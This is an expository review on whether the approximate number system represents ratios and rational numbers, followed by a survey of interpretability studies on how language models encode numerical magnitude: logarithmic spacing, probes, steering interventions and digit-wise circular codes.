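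Clarke and Beck acknowledge that no study has settled whether infants use ratios of one part to another or fractions of the whole. They suggest testing this by adding more colours. If a jar has 16 pink lollipops and 4 black ones, adding 20 white ones leaves the ratio of pink to black at 4:1 but halves the pink share from 80 to 40 percent.

Similar limits are also weaker evidence for a shared system than they seem. If infants derive a ratio from two noisy numbers, comparing two ratios involves four noisy values, whereas comparing two numbers involves only two. In the logarithmic model, two ratios must therefore differ by √2 times as much on the log scale as two numbers for infants to tell them apart equally well. An infant who needs numbers to differ by a factor of 1.5 would need ratios to differ by a factor of about 1.8, and an infant who needs a factor of 2 for numbers would need about 2.7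 for ratios. McCrink and Wynn's results are compatible with the first case but not the second, unless infants reduced the noise by averaging over many displays.

Denison and Xu (2014) tested whether infants aged 10 to 12 months would use the ratio to get a lollipop they wanted. They first found out whether each infant preferred pink or black lollipops. The infant then saw two transparent jars, and the experimenter moved one lollipop from each jar into a separate opaque cup without showing its colour. In one comparison, the first jar held 16 pink and 4 black lollipops and the second held 24 pink and 96 black. Infants who preferred pink walked or crawled to the cup with the lollipop from the first jar, although the second jar had more pink lollipops. Their chance of getting a pink one was 80 percent from the first jar and 20 percent from the second.

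Denison and Xu did not control for area, so infants could have compared the amounts of pink and black in each jar. With these numbers, they could also have noticed that pink outnumbered black in one jar but not in the other, without representing how large either ratio was.

Szkudlarek and Brannon (2021) showed six- to eight-year-olds pictures of two gumball machines, each with blue and white gumballs, and asked which was more likely to produce a particular colour. One version showed the gumballs as dots, and the other gave the number of each colour in numerals. The children succeeded with both, although they had not begun to study fractions at school. Further analyses ruled out simpler strategies, such as choosing the machine with more of the desired colour or fewer of the other. The study controlled for area in the dot version, and area could hardly have helped with numerals. But children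 of this age can count and read numerals, so their success with numerals does not by itself show that they used the approximate number system.

Matthews and Chesney (2015) had college students pick the larger of two fractions shown in different forms. In some trials, one fraction was written, such as 4/7, and the other was a pair of dot arrays standing for the numerator and denominator. In others, one was a pair of dot arrays and the other a pair of circles whose areas stood for the numerator and denominator. The students answered too quickly to have counted the dots, and their errors and response times followed Weber's law. Changing the form does not by itself remove area as a cue, because a student could estimate the ratio between two dot arrays from their total areas.

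Clarke and Beck think this experiment suggests that people use the approximate number system to represent ratios between whole numbers. But the areas of two circles have a ratio even though there are no whole numbers to compare. So the students' success fits equally well with a general ability to compare ratios of any magnitudes, which is closer to Burge's view.

Monkeys and apes also distinguish ratios. In Rakoczy and colleagues (2014), apes did a version of the task with two jars. But Clarke and Beck call the evidence provisional, since some of it may reflect ratios between areas. They recommend comparing ratios across senses and using dots joined by lines. In a lollipop task, for instance, joining the pink lollipops in pairs should make a jar less attractive to an infant who likes pink, even if the lines add pink to the display. They would also like more direct tests of whether people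 and animals treat 4:8 and 16:32 as the same.

### Is a ratio a further number?

Even if the system represents ratios between numbers, it may not represent rational numbers. Someone can see that there are three pink lollipops for every two black ones without thinking of a single number, 1.5, that measures the relation. Peacocke argues in *Distinguishing the specific from the recognitional and the canonical* that ratios are fundamentally ratios of magnitudes. On his view, a system can appreciate that 6:4, 12:8 and 3:2 are the same ratio without representing that ratio as a number. To represent it as a number, the system would have to place it on a line of rational numbers.

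Clarke and Beck reply that if this means putting ratios in order, such as 6:4 below 7:4, then the schoolchildren and college students in the experiments above already do so when they pick the more favourable of two ratios. But Euclid's theory also orders ratios, and it does so without treating them as numbers. It defines a as having a greater ratio to b than c has to d if, for some whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than nb but mc is not greater than nd. For example, 16:4 is greater than 24:96 because, when m and n are both 1, 16 is greater than 4 but 24 is not greater than 96. Peacocke could therefore ask for evidence that the system orders ratios among whole numbers, which would require it to place 7:2, for instance, above three and below four.

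Ball draws the distinction differently, treating rational numbers as extensive magnitudes, or sizes, and ratios as intensities. Extensive magnitudes can be added, so 1/2 and 1/4 make 3/4. Combining ratios instead gives a value between them, just as mixing hot and cold water gives an intermediate temperature. If one jar has one pink lollipop and two black, and another has one pink and four black, pouring them together gives two pink to six black, or 1:3. Ball's criterion suggests testing whether the system can add rational numbers. Clarke and Beck welcome the test but know of no evidence that bears on it directly.

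Such a test would be hard to design. Suppose half of twelve dots turn red, and then another quarter of the twelve do. A child who judged that three quarters were now red might have added six dots to three and compared the total with twelve, without adding fractions.

Yousif suggests that people may judge small objects to be fewer because they treat them as parts of objects. This idea may lead to a better experiment. If the system treated three discs and half a disc as three and a half discs, it would be adding a fraction to a whole number. But half a disc also has half the area, so experimenters would first have to rule out that the system was responding to area.

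Lyons raises two other objections in *Contents of the approximate number system* (2021). First, he says the evidence does not show that the system represents fractions greater than one. Clarke and Beck reply that even 1/2 would be a rational number that is not a natural number, and that people who can choose the better of two ratios presumably distinguish 2:3 from 3:2. Second, he thinks the system's imprecision calls for contents such as "13ish", whereas rational numbers make its contents more precise. Clarke and Beck reply that an imprecise content could be a range of rational numbers. This removes the apparent conflict, but the claim that the system represents an imprecise range of fractions still needs the same evidence as the claim that it represents a single fraction.

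Gómez points out that people compare single digits faster when the digits are further apart in value, but that this is not consistently true of written fractions. Clarke and Beck reply that the system might represent rational numbers without linking them to written fractions.

Several commentators, among them Hecht, Mills and colleagues in *Not so rational* (2021), think a separate system computes ratios for numbers, lengths, durations and other quantities. Clarke and Beck say this is compatible with their proposal, because they define the approximate number system by its function of representing numbers in accordance with Weber's law. The approximate number system could share a ratio-processing component with other systems, much as the lungs belong to both the respiratory and the circulatory system. However, if that component produced the same output for a 2:3 ratio of dots as for a 2:3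 ratio of lengths, the output would represent a ratio of magnitudes in general. Something more would be needed for it to represent a number.

Hubbard and Matthews report that how well people distinguish ratios does not correlate with how well they distinguish whole numbers, and that training on whole numbers does not improve performance with ratios. These findings are hard to reconcile with Clarke and Beck's suggestion that the system first estimates two whole numbers and then derives a ratio from them. As Clarke and Beck point out, they are equally hard to reconcile with a general ratio system that takes its input from the number system. In either case, more precise estimates of number should produce more precise ratios.

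The experiments therefore give reasonable support to the claim that people and some animals represent ratios between numbers. The claim that they represent these ratios as rational numbers still needs evidence that the system can add the ratios or order them among whole numbers.

### Why precision cannot settle the question

Marshall argued in 2017 that the system cannot represent rational numbers because they, like distances, are dense, meaning that there is always another between any two. It might represent 2.5 and 2.75, but there is no evidence that it can represent 2.7452294861. Clarke and Beck reply that this objection relies on the strong sensitivity principle, which they have already rejected. A system can represent some rational numbers without representing all of them, just as it can represent seven but presumably not a trillion.

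Denseness makes it harder to tell whether a system represents rational or real numbers, because there are fractions as close as we like to √2. For example, 7/5 is about 1 percent below it, and 17/12 is less than 0.2 percent above. No matter how precisely an animal distinguished quantities, its choices would be compatible with its representing a nearby fraction instead of √2. A typical adult, with a Weber fraction of about 0.15, would have trouble distinguishing even 7/5 from √2.

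Evidence that the system represents irrational numbers would have to come from the calculations it performs. Clarke and Beck suggest looking for signs that it computes square roots or logarithms. They warn that someone who can judge a circle's area from its radius may not be using numbers at all, since people may perceive lengths and areas without units. Experimenters would also have to rule out rational approximations.

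Clarke and Beck suspect that the system cannot represent irrational numbers because it starts with whole items and then takes the ratio of one collection to another. No ratio between two whole numbers equals an irrational number such as √2. If so, this calculation would limit what the system can represent even if the neural magnitudes involved were perfectly continuous.

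## What do magnitude directions in language models look like?

People's errors reveal little about whether the brain spaces numbers evenly or logarithmically. In a language model, researchers can measure the spacing directly. They put many numbers into sentences, record the hidden state for each number as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and measure the distances between the points.

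If the points for 1 to 1,000 all lay on a straight line one metre long, four of them would fall at the positions shown in the table.

| Number | Even spacing | Logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 10 | 0.9 cm | 33.3 cm |
| 100 | 9.9 cm | 66.7 cm |
| 1,000 | 100 cm | 100 cm |

If the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are evenly spaced along a one-metre line, the distance between two of them is proportional to |n₁ − n₂|, so 700 and 1,000 are about 30 centimetres apart, and 1 and 10 are less than one centimetre apart. With logarithmic spacing, the distance is proportional to |log n₁ − log n₂|, so 1 and 10 are about 33 centimetres apart, and 700 and 1,000 only about 5. A language model's hidden states also carry information about the rest of the sentence, so the points for different numbers never lie on one line, and the spacing researchers find depends partly on their method.

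### Projecting the numbers onto one axis

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for the first principal component of the hidden states, the axis along which they vary most. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of forty numbers around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt gave three random numbers, each followed by an equals sign and the same number again, and ended with a new number and an equals sign. They took the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the cases in which the model then produced the right number.

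This procedure doesn't use information about which hidden state belongs to which number, so it doesn't force the numbers into order. They were still nearly in order in five of the six models, with rank correlations of 0.93 or more. To measure the spacing, AlQuabeh and colleagues calculated the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. With even spacing the factor is 10, since the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100. With logarithmic spacing all the gaps are equal, so the factor is 1. A factor below 1 means that the scale is even more compressed than a logarithmic one.

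They also used partial least squares to look for a second axis. This method finds the direction along which the hidden states best follow a target, here the numbers themselves. The table gives each method's results at the layer where it worked best.

| Model | Rank correlation, main axis | Growth factor, main axis | Growth factor, axis fitted to the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
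| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

On the main axis, the spacing is close to logarithmic or more compressed. The highest factor, 1.33, corresponds to a scale of about n^0.12, which is still far closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. Every model looks less compressed on the fitted axis, which AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute to the target pulling this axis towards even spacing. In Mistral-7B, the gaps appear to grow faster than those between the numbers themselves, but the standard deviation of that figure is 8.28, so it is unreliable.

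The main axis can also fail to preserve the numbers' order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers were badly jumbled on that axis, but their rank correlation on the fitted axis was 0.93. The hidden states encoded the order, but their largest variation was not by order. In all six models, the main axis accounted for only 31 to 60 percent of the variation. A claim about the spacing of numbers in a model is therefore always about a particular direction or about distances in the whole space.

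### Why a linear probe can succeed on a logarithmic scale

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, using 9,000 addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. The probes could read out the two input numbers well at every layer. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, did no better.

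The probes in this study predicted log₂ n, not n, because Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid numerical problems with such a wide range. "Linearly" in the title means that a linear function of the hidden state gives the logarithm. The study therefore doesn't conflict with logarithmic spacing, but it doesn't test it against even spacing. The title has caused some confusion. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite the study for the view that models space numbers evenly, as does Cacioli (2026) in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*.

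Cacioli's way of reconciling the supposed conflict is still useful. A probe for n itself can work even where the spacing is logarithmic, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. Between 50 and 60, the curve departs from a straight line by at most about 2 percent of its rise over that range, compared with up to 58 percent between 1 and 1,000. Testing a probe only on neighbouring numbers will therefore reveal little of the curvature.

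Extra dimensions can also let a probe recover n even when the spacing looks logarithmic. Suppose the hidden state had one coordinate equal to log₁₀ n, which runs from 0 to 3, and another equal to n/10,000, which runs from 0 to 0.1. The distances between points would depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, so the spacing would look logarithmic. But a probe could recover n exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 10,000. A probe's success is therefore very weak evidence about which information dominates the distances.

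The probes were also less precise than the high correlations suggest. At every layer, they came within 1 percent of the true number less than half the time. In a set of numbers with two to ten digits, digit count alone would explain about 99 percent of the variance in log₂ n, so a probe could reach a correlation near 1 by tracking only digit count.

### Comparing every pair of distances

Cacioli, an independent researcher, avoided choosing an axis by measuring the distances between all pairs of numbers. His study is a single-author preprint on small models, but he preregistered his hypotheses and analyses and reported the ones that failed. He mainly tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and later added Qwen-2.5-7B as an exploratory test on a third model family.

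He chose 26 values from 1 to 1,000, put each into five sentences such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and averaged the five hidden states. That gives 325 pairs of numbers at each layer. He then tested whether the distances between these averages followed |n₁ − n₂|, |log n₁ − log n₂| or the difference between the numbers raised to some power.

The logarithmic scale fitted the distances better than the linear one at all 16 layers that Cacioli had chosen as primary, roughly the second half of each main model, and with both ways of measuring distance. At the best layers of Llama, logarithmic differences explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance in distance, and plain differences 14 to 32 percent. When he fitted a power of n, the exponent was about 0.01, which makes the curve practically logarithmic. Qwen showed the same preference at its 14 primary layers, but the fit was looser, with the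 logarithmic scale explaining at most 54 percent of the variance if we exclude the last layer, which Cacioli suspects is an artefact.

The pattern was just as strong in the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no instruction tuning. The pattern therefore seems to arise when a model learns to predict text. Cacioli also controlled for digit count, tokenisation and word frequency. He claims only that the distances are compressed in a roughly logarithmic way, not that the model stores a logarithm, because any smooth scale that squeezes large numbers together would give similar results.

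### Why might the spacing be logarithmic?

One explanation is a theory called efficient coding. Suppose a system can distinguish only a hundred positions on its scale. If it spreads them evenly from 1 to 1,000, one position covers all the numbers from 1 to 10, which are common, while another covers 991 to 1,000, which are rare. The scale carries the most information when every position is used equally often, so the gap between neighbouring numbers should be proportional to how frequent they are.

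If the number n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, its position on the best scale is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like the logarithm of n. Numbers between 10 and 100 then occur about as often in total as numbers between 100 and 1,000, so the two ranges take up about the same length of the scale.

Cacioli checked the frequencies of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The numbers appeared about six million times in total, and their frequency fell with size roughly as 1/n^0.77, more slowly than 1/n. He considers this close enough to 1/n to produce approximately logarithmic compression, citing work by Deep Ganguli and Eero Simoncelli as showing that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 does so.

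The simplest version of the theory doesn't bear this out. The running total of 1/n^0.77 grows like its integral:

∫ n^(−0.77) dn = n^0.23 / 0.23 + constant

So the predicted scale is about n^0.23, not a logarithm. On the one-metre line, 10 would lie at 18 centimetres and 100 at 48, whereas a logarithmic scale would put them at 33 and 67. Each gap between powers of ten would be 1.7 times the previous one. An exponent of 0.5 would give a square-root scale, which is even further from a logarithm. More elaborate versions of efficient coding may predict a different scale, but they would need extra assumptions about what the model is optimising.

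The models Cacioli tested compress numbers more than this simple calculation predicts, with a fitted exponent near 0.01 instead of 0.23. The main axes that AlQuabeh and colleagues found also have growth factors below 1.7. Cacioli suggests that numbers have to share a crowded space with everything else the model represents, which would favour stronger compression. Efficient coding may also be the wrong explanation. The theory assumes that resolution is scarce, which isn't obvious for numbers in a vector with 4,096 entries. OpenWebText also isn't the data companies used to train these models. Cacioli acknowledges that his evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to train models on text with altered number frequencies and see whether the spacing changes.

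### Logarithmic spacing without noise

Close spacing alone would not cause mistakes. The logarithmic model of human performance also requires noise, and a language model's hidden states have essentially none. The points for 999 and 1,000 may lie very close together, but later layers can magnify any fixed difference between them that is larger than the computer's rounding error.

Models compare ordinary numerals very well. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports 100 percent accuracy when both numerals are in the same notation, and Llama-3-8B scored 99.9 percent on Cacioli's version of this task. Logarithmic spacing therefore does not by itself make a system approximate.

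Varied context can make numbers harder to decode from a model's hidden states, somewhat as noise would. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-7B to predict the logarithms of numbers. Its median error was about 2.3 percent on questions with a fixed wording and 19 percent on numbers in scientific papers. They suspect that numbers play many more roles in papers, and that the model may represent numbers in different roles in different parts of its hidden-state space. But these are the probe's errors across many sentences, and a later layer of the model might decode the same hidden states more accurately.

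A model's Weber fraction also means something different from a person's. Someone who compares the same two dot arrays a hundred times will be right only some of the time. Cacioli had each model give its single most likely answer, so it would give the same answer each time a question was repeated. A model with 75 percent accuracy would therefore get the same quarter of the questions wrong every time.

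### Comparing quantities in different forms

Cacioli made the comparison harder by asking the models which of two differently worded quantities was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3. Llama answered 78.5 percent correctly, and its accuracy depended on the ratio. Cacioli estimated its Weber fraction at 0.20, within the 0.10 to 0.25 range he gives for humans. Qwen answered 83.9 percent correctly and had a Weber fraction of 0.18. But the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen, so both estimates are weak evidence about whether the models resemble people. Mistral answered 74.8 percent correctly. Its accuracy followed the absolute difference more closely than the ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53.

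Llama's resemblance to humans looks even weaker across the whole range of ratios. The logarithmic model predicts that a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right 57 percent of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama was right 75 percent of the time at 1.05 and 89 percent at 3, better than such a person on the hard pairs and much worse on the easy ones. Noise in a sense of magnitude would not make anyone miss one in nine comparisons at a ratio of 3, so Llama's errors probably have other causes, such as misreading an expression.

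Mistral's results are harder to interpret because the preprint contradicts itself. One table lists Mistral's accuracy at comparing plain numerals as 50 percent, and Cacioli concludes that the model has a working scale for numbers but cannot use it. Elsewhere, in reporting an intervention, he writes that both main models scored close to 100 percent on plain numerals. His conclusion about Mistral depends on the 50 percent figure being right. It would be odd for a model to get three quarters of the harder comparisons right if it could not choose between 47 and 83.

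Cacioli also tested durations from one second to one year and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. The spacing of the hidden states was again compressed, though a power of the quantity fitted durations better than the logarithm at 9 of Llama's 16 layers. Yet Llama and Mistral were at chance when asked which duration or distance was larger. This might mean that a model can have an orderly scale that it doesn't use. But the questions mixed seconds, minutes and days, so the models might equally have failed because they couldn't convert units. The hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less similar than those for two different durations in the same unit. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but didn't run it.

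Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap between hidden states and answers with numerals in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. After one worked example, seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters each answered 50 to 70 percent of the questions correctly. A linear probe trained to tell which number was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question was right 94 to 99 percent of the time. Two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number, apparently because the correct answer had come second in the worked example. When the researchers swapped the order in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to the first number.

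The comparison between probe and model isn't entirely fair, since the probe learned from 8,000 examples and the model had only one. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same task, their average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 percent. It reached 95 percent when the training also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the comparison, although Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. This suggests that clearer internal comparisons help a model answer, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers retrained the models rather than changing a hidden state while a model was answering.

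Larger models do much better on this task. GPT-4.1 answered 94 percent correctly. Even with up to five worked examples, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got only 75 to 85 percent right when the two numbers were within about 7 percent of each other. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4.1's weights, so Yuchi and colleagues could not examine its hidden states.

### Changing the hidden state

Interventions give better evidence of whether a model uses a magnitude direction. Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to add four-digit numbers and pushed its hidden states towards larger values, along the direction their probe had found for the answer. Pushing at layers 14 to 19 made the model's answer larger on 73 percent of 1,000 problems. For example, its answer to 2,936 + 3,519 changed from 6,455 to 12,515. The same push at layers 25 to 30 left the answer unchanged, and at layers 0 to 5 it produced gibberish.

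Any larger number counts as a success in the 73 percent figure. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, but it does not show that a push of a given length adds or multiplies by a given amount. Zhu and colleagues also found that each number can be read from the hidden states at later words in the prompt. These later copies have little effect on the answer, since the output hardly changed when the researchers replaced the hidden states at most of these positions with those from a different problem.

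Cacioli made similar changes while Llama and Mistral compared differently worded quantities, and compared the effects with those of pushes in ten random directions. At Llama's layer 5, moving along the magnitude direction changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times as much as a random push. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Cacioli takes this to mean that the layers with the clearest logarithmic pattern are not the ones where the model compares quantities. Changes at layer 23 may simply come too late to have much effect. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the number tokens in Mistral-7B mattered before about layer 14 but had little effect after layer 20, when the model had already passed the information on.

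There are several reasons to treat Cacioli's contrast as provisional:

- **The probe.** He found the magnitude direction by fitting a probe with 4,096 dimensions to 26 points. With so many more dimensions than points, some linear function will fit any set of 26 labels perfectly, and infinitely many directions fit equally well. He did check that the main axis of variation correlated with the logarithm of the number, but he tested only one direction per layer.
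- **The effect at layer 23.** The text gives an average change of 0.011 in probability, and the table gives 0.001. The first is less than half the effect at layer 5, and the second less than a twentieth. The reported ratio of 1.2 agrees with the text, which puts the effect of random pushes at 0.009.
- **The second model.** In Mistral, the ratio was 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at the layer with the clearest pattern, which is hardly a contrast.

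A push along a single line could also miss information that a late layer reads in a more complicated way, as Cacioli acknowledges.

### Birth years, populations and dates

Magnitude directions also exist for quantities whose values the prompt doesn't state. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the hidden state at the end of the name. They did this for six properties, with 1,000 people or places for each, and used partial least squares to predict the model's own answers from the hidden states. The predictions accounted for at least 79 percent of the variance for birth year, death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 43 percent for elevation. Most of the information lay in two to six of the hidden state's 5,120 dimensions.

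They then moved the hidden state along these directions. The model correctly gives Popper's birth year as 1902. Pushing progressively harder one way changed the answer to 1929, then 1932, then 1941. Pushing the other way changed it to 1887 and 1882, but then it jumped to 1619 and returned to 1888. For Zittau, a town in Germany, the model's population figure rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, while pushing the other way lowered it to 12,000.

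These answers mostly rise and fall as expected, which Heinzerling and Inui call "monotonic". They don't reveal an even or a logarithmic scale, since equal steps along the direction produce neither equal differences nor equal ratios. The answer 7.5 billion is roughly the world's population, so the model may be producing familiar figures rather than values from a smooth scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues also found weaker ordering for such properties than for plain numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth years and 0.63 for populations, and in Llama-3.2-1B it was close to zero for birth years.

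Language models can space the same numerals differently as years than as numbers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had twelve models rate the similarity of every pair of numerals from 1525 to 2524. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with up to 72 billion parameters. When the prompt called the numerals numbers, the difference between their logarithms predicted most models' ratings best. When it called them years, most models' ratings fitted a scale that starts at the present and becomes more compressed further into the past or future. On such a scale, 2015 and 2020 are farther apart than 1600 and 1610.

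Li and colleagues fixed the present at 2025 in this analysis. A separate estimate for the five models with a clear reference point placed that point between 2010 and 2024. In the hidden states of the Qwen models, probes could first read out the ordinary logarithmic distance between two years. In later layers, that distance became harder to read out, and the distance measured from the present became easier.

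The result for years is more informative than the result for numbers. The larger models that Li and colleagues tested may well space numbers logarithmically, but the range from 1525 to 2524 is too narrow to tell. Over that range, a logarithmic curve departs from a straight line by only about 6 percent of its rise, and Li and colleagues did not include plain numerical difference among the scales they compared.

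### One direction or several?

Language models may keep similar relative distances between numbers from one task to another while representing the numbers along different directions. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5 sentences that used the numbers 1 to 9 to express quantity, comparison, arithmetic or order. The pattern of distances between numbers was much the same in each kind of sentence, and numbers whose ratio was closer to 1 had more similar hidden states. But in the version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, the main dimensions for one kind of sentence usually captured less than a fifth of the variation in another.

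In the same model, the magnitude direction was almost at right angles (88.8 degrees) to the direction separating odd from even numbers, and at 68.8 degrees to the direction separating primes from composites. The choice of numbers may explain both results. From 1 to 9, the odd and the even numbers each average exactly 5, so parity is unrelated to size. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so any direction that separates them will tend to align partly with the magnitude direction.

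Yuchi and colleagues found a similar limit with notation. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation explained more than 99.8 percent of the variance in the logarithms of the numbers. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56 percent on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34 percent on decimals. One direction works for both forms, but training a probe on only one form does not reliably find it.

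## Do those directions track magnitude or features of numerals?

Hidden states that are ordered by the size of a number may instead track a feature of the written numeral. Larger numbers have more digits, occur less often in text and, in many models, take up more tokens. They also share fewer digits with small numbers. Edit distance, a common measure of how much two numerals differ as strings, is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The table compares three numbers on these measures.

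| Pair | Numerical difference | Ratio | Difference in digit count | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 and 199 | 99 | 1.99 | 0 | 2 |
| 99 and 199 | 100 | 2.01 | 1 | 1 |

The closest pair is 99 and 100 in value, 100 and 199 in length, and 99 and 199 in spelling.

Digit count is the hardest of these confounds to rule out, because the length of a numeral grows with the logarithm of the number. A model that tracked only length would space 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally, as a logarithmic scale does. The two scales differ only between powers of ten, where numerals have the same length, so a model tracking length would put 100 and 999 at the same point.

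### Controls for length and frequency

AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated their search for a main axis using random letter strings of the same lengths as the numerals. They gave each letter a value and read the strings as numbers in base 26, so longer strings mostly counted as larger. In GPT-2 Large, the rank correlation was 0.95 for numbers and 0.11 for letters, and in Llama-2-7B it was 0.97 and 0.45. But in Mistral-7B and Pythia-2.8B, the correlation for letters reached 0.89, nearly as high as for numbers. In Pythia, the compression was also almost the same, with a growth factor of 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers. The order of numbers on the main axis in Mistral and Pythia may therefore come largely from the length of the numerals.

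To test whether numeral length explains the distances between hidden states, Cacioli measured how much of their variance log magnitude and digit count each explain after controlling for the other. Log magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent and digit count 8 to 15 percent. The two are hard to separate in his 26 numbers, because digit count alone explains about 86 percent of the variance in their logarithms. The result depends on differences between numbers of the same length, such as 20 and 90. Token count can't explain the pattern in Llama-3-8B, where all but one of the 26 numbers are single tokens.

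To test whether the number scale was a scale of frequency, Cacioli chose 26 nouns to which the model assigned about the same probabilities as the numbers. If it was, the nouns should have lined up by frequency too. The distances between the nouns correlated with their differences in meaning (0.41 to 0.66) but hardly with frequency (0.04 to 0.17). This test is fairly easy to pass, because nouns differ in meaning in so many ways that a modest effect of frequency would be hard to see.

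### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent numbers digit by digit. They started from the mistakes Llama-3-8B makes when adding several numbers. When the correct answer is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. With four to eight numbers to add, only one digit was wrong in about 80 percent of the errors, and it was often not the last.

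The same model compared pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units differed, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. Weber's law predicts that accuracy would instead rise sharply from units to hundreds. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would do little better than chance with 501 and 505, but would almost never get 301 and 601 wrong.

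Levy and Geva then looked for the digits in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used circular probes, which are linear maps from the hidden state to a plane where the digits 0 to 9 are arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0. Each digit position has its own probe, so the tens probe is fitted to map a number with 7 as its tens digit to the 7 on the circle. Fitted on 1,800 numbers, the probes recovered every digit of a new number 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral, on average across all but the earliest layers. A single circular probe with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, gave the right number less than 1 percent of the time.

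That failure is weak evidence against a magnitude scale. Neighbouring positions on the large clock are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on a clock of ten digits, so a hidden state could encode a number's size to within 1 percent and still usually fail this test. The results for other bases are more informative, because clocks for base 9 or base 11 are about as coarse as those for base 10, yet accuracy in other bases was mostly no higher than 20 percent. The code is therefore tied to the base people write numbers in.

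Changing these codes also changes the model's answers. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated the circular code for one digit by half a turn, which should change 375 to 325 if the digit is the tens. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A comparable shift along a linear magnitude direction, meant to produce a particular number, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. But this test too requires an exact number, which favours a code for digits. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may have several redundant codes.

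Llama-3-8B receives 375 as one token, so it has to learn which digits the number contains and can't simply copy them from the input. Training also affects whether such a digit code appears. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a circular probe could find a number's last digit from its token embedding, the vector a model assigns to a token before its first layer. The probe was right 84 percent of the time for a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11 percent of the time, about chance, for one trained on three-digit addition.

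A point moving round a circle traces a wave in each coordinate, so these codes are a kind of sinusoidal, or wave-like, code. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared four probes on the embeddings of 0 to 999 in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A probe built from sine waves of different lengths recovered the exact number almost every time in most models, and did better than probes for the number or its logarithm. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which made errors on only 0.05 percent of addition problems even though its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern.

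The waves are also much the same across models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that eight models from three families shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. They also tested hidden states from ordinary text about times, recipes, medicine and arithmetic. Their wave-based probes recovered the exact number more than 90 percent of the time at most layers, and probes fitted to one middle layer of a small Llama model worked on its other layers.

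### How a scale and circles fit into one hidden state

Digit codes and a magnitude direction can exist side by side because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. Suppose that three of them hold these coordinates for the number n:

(log₁₀ n, r cos(2πn/10), r sin(2πn/10))

The first is a logarithmic magnitude scale. The other two form a clock of radius r for the units digit. The squared distance between two numbers is then

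(log₁₀ n₁ − log₁₀ n₂)² + 4r² sin²(π(n₁ − n₂)/10)

The table gives the distances from 20 when r = 0.2.

| Compared with 20 | Distance on the scale | Distance on the clock | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

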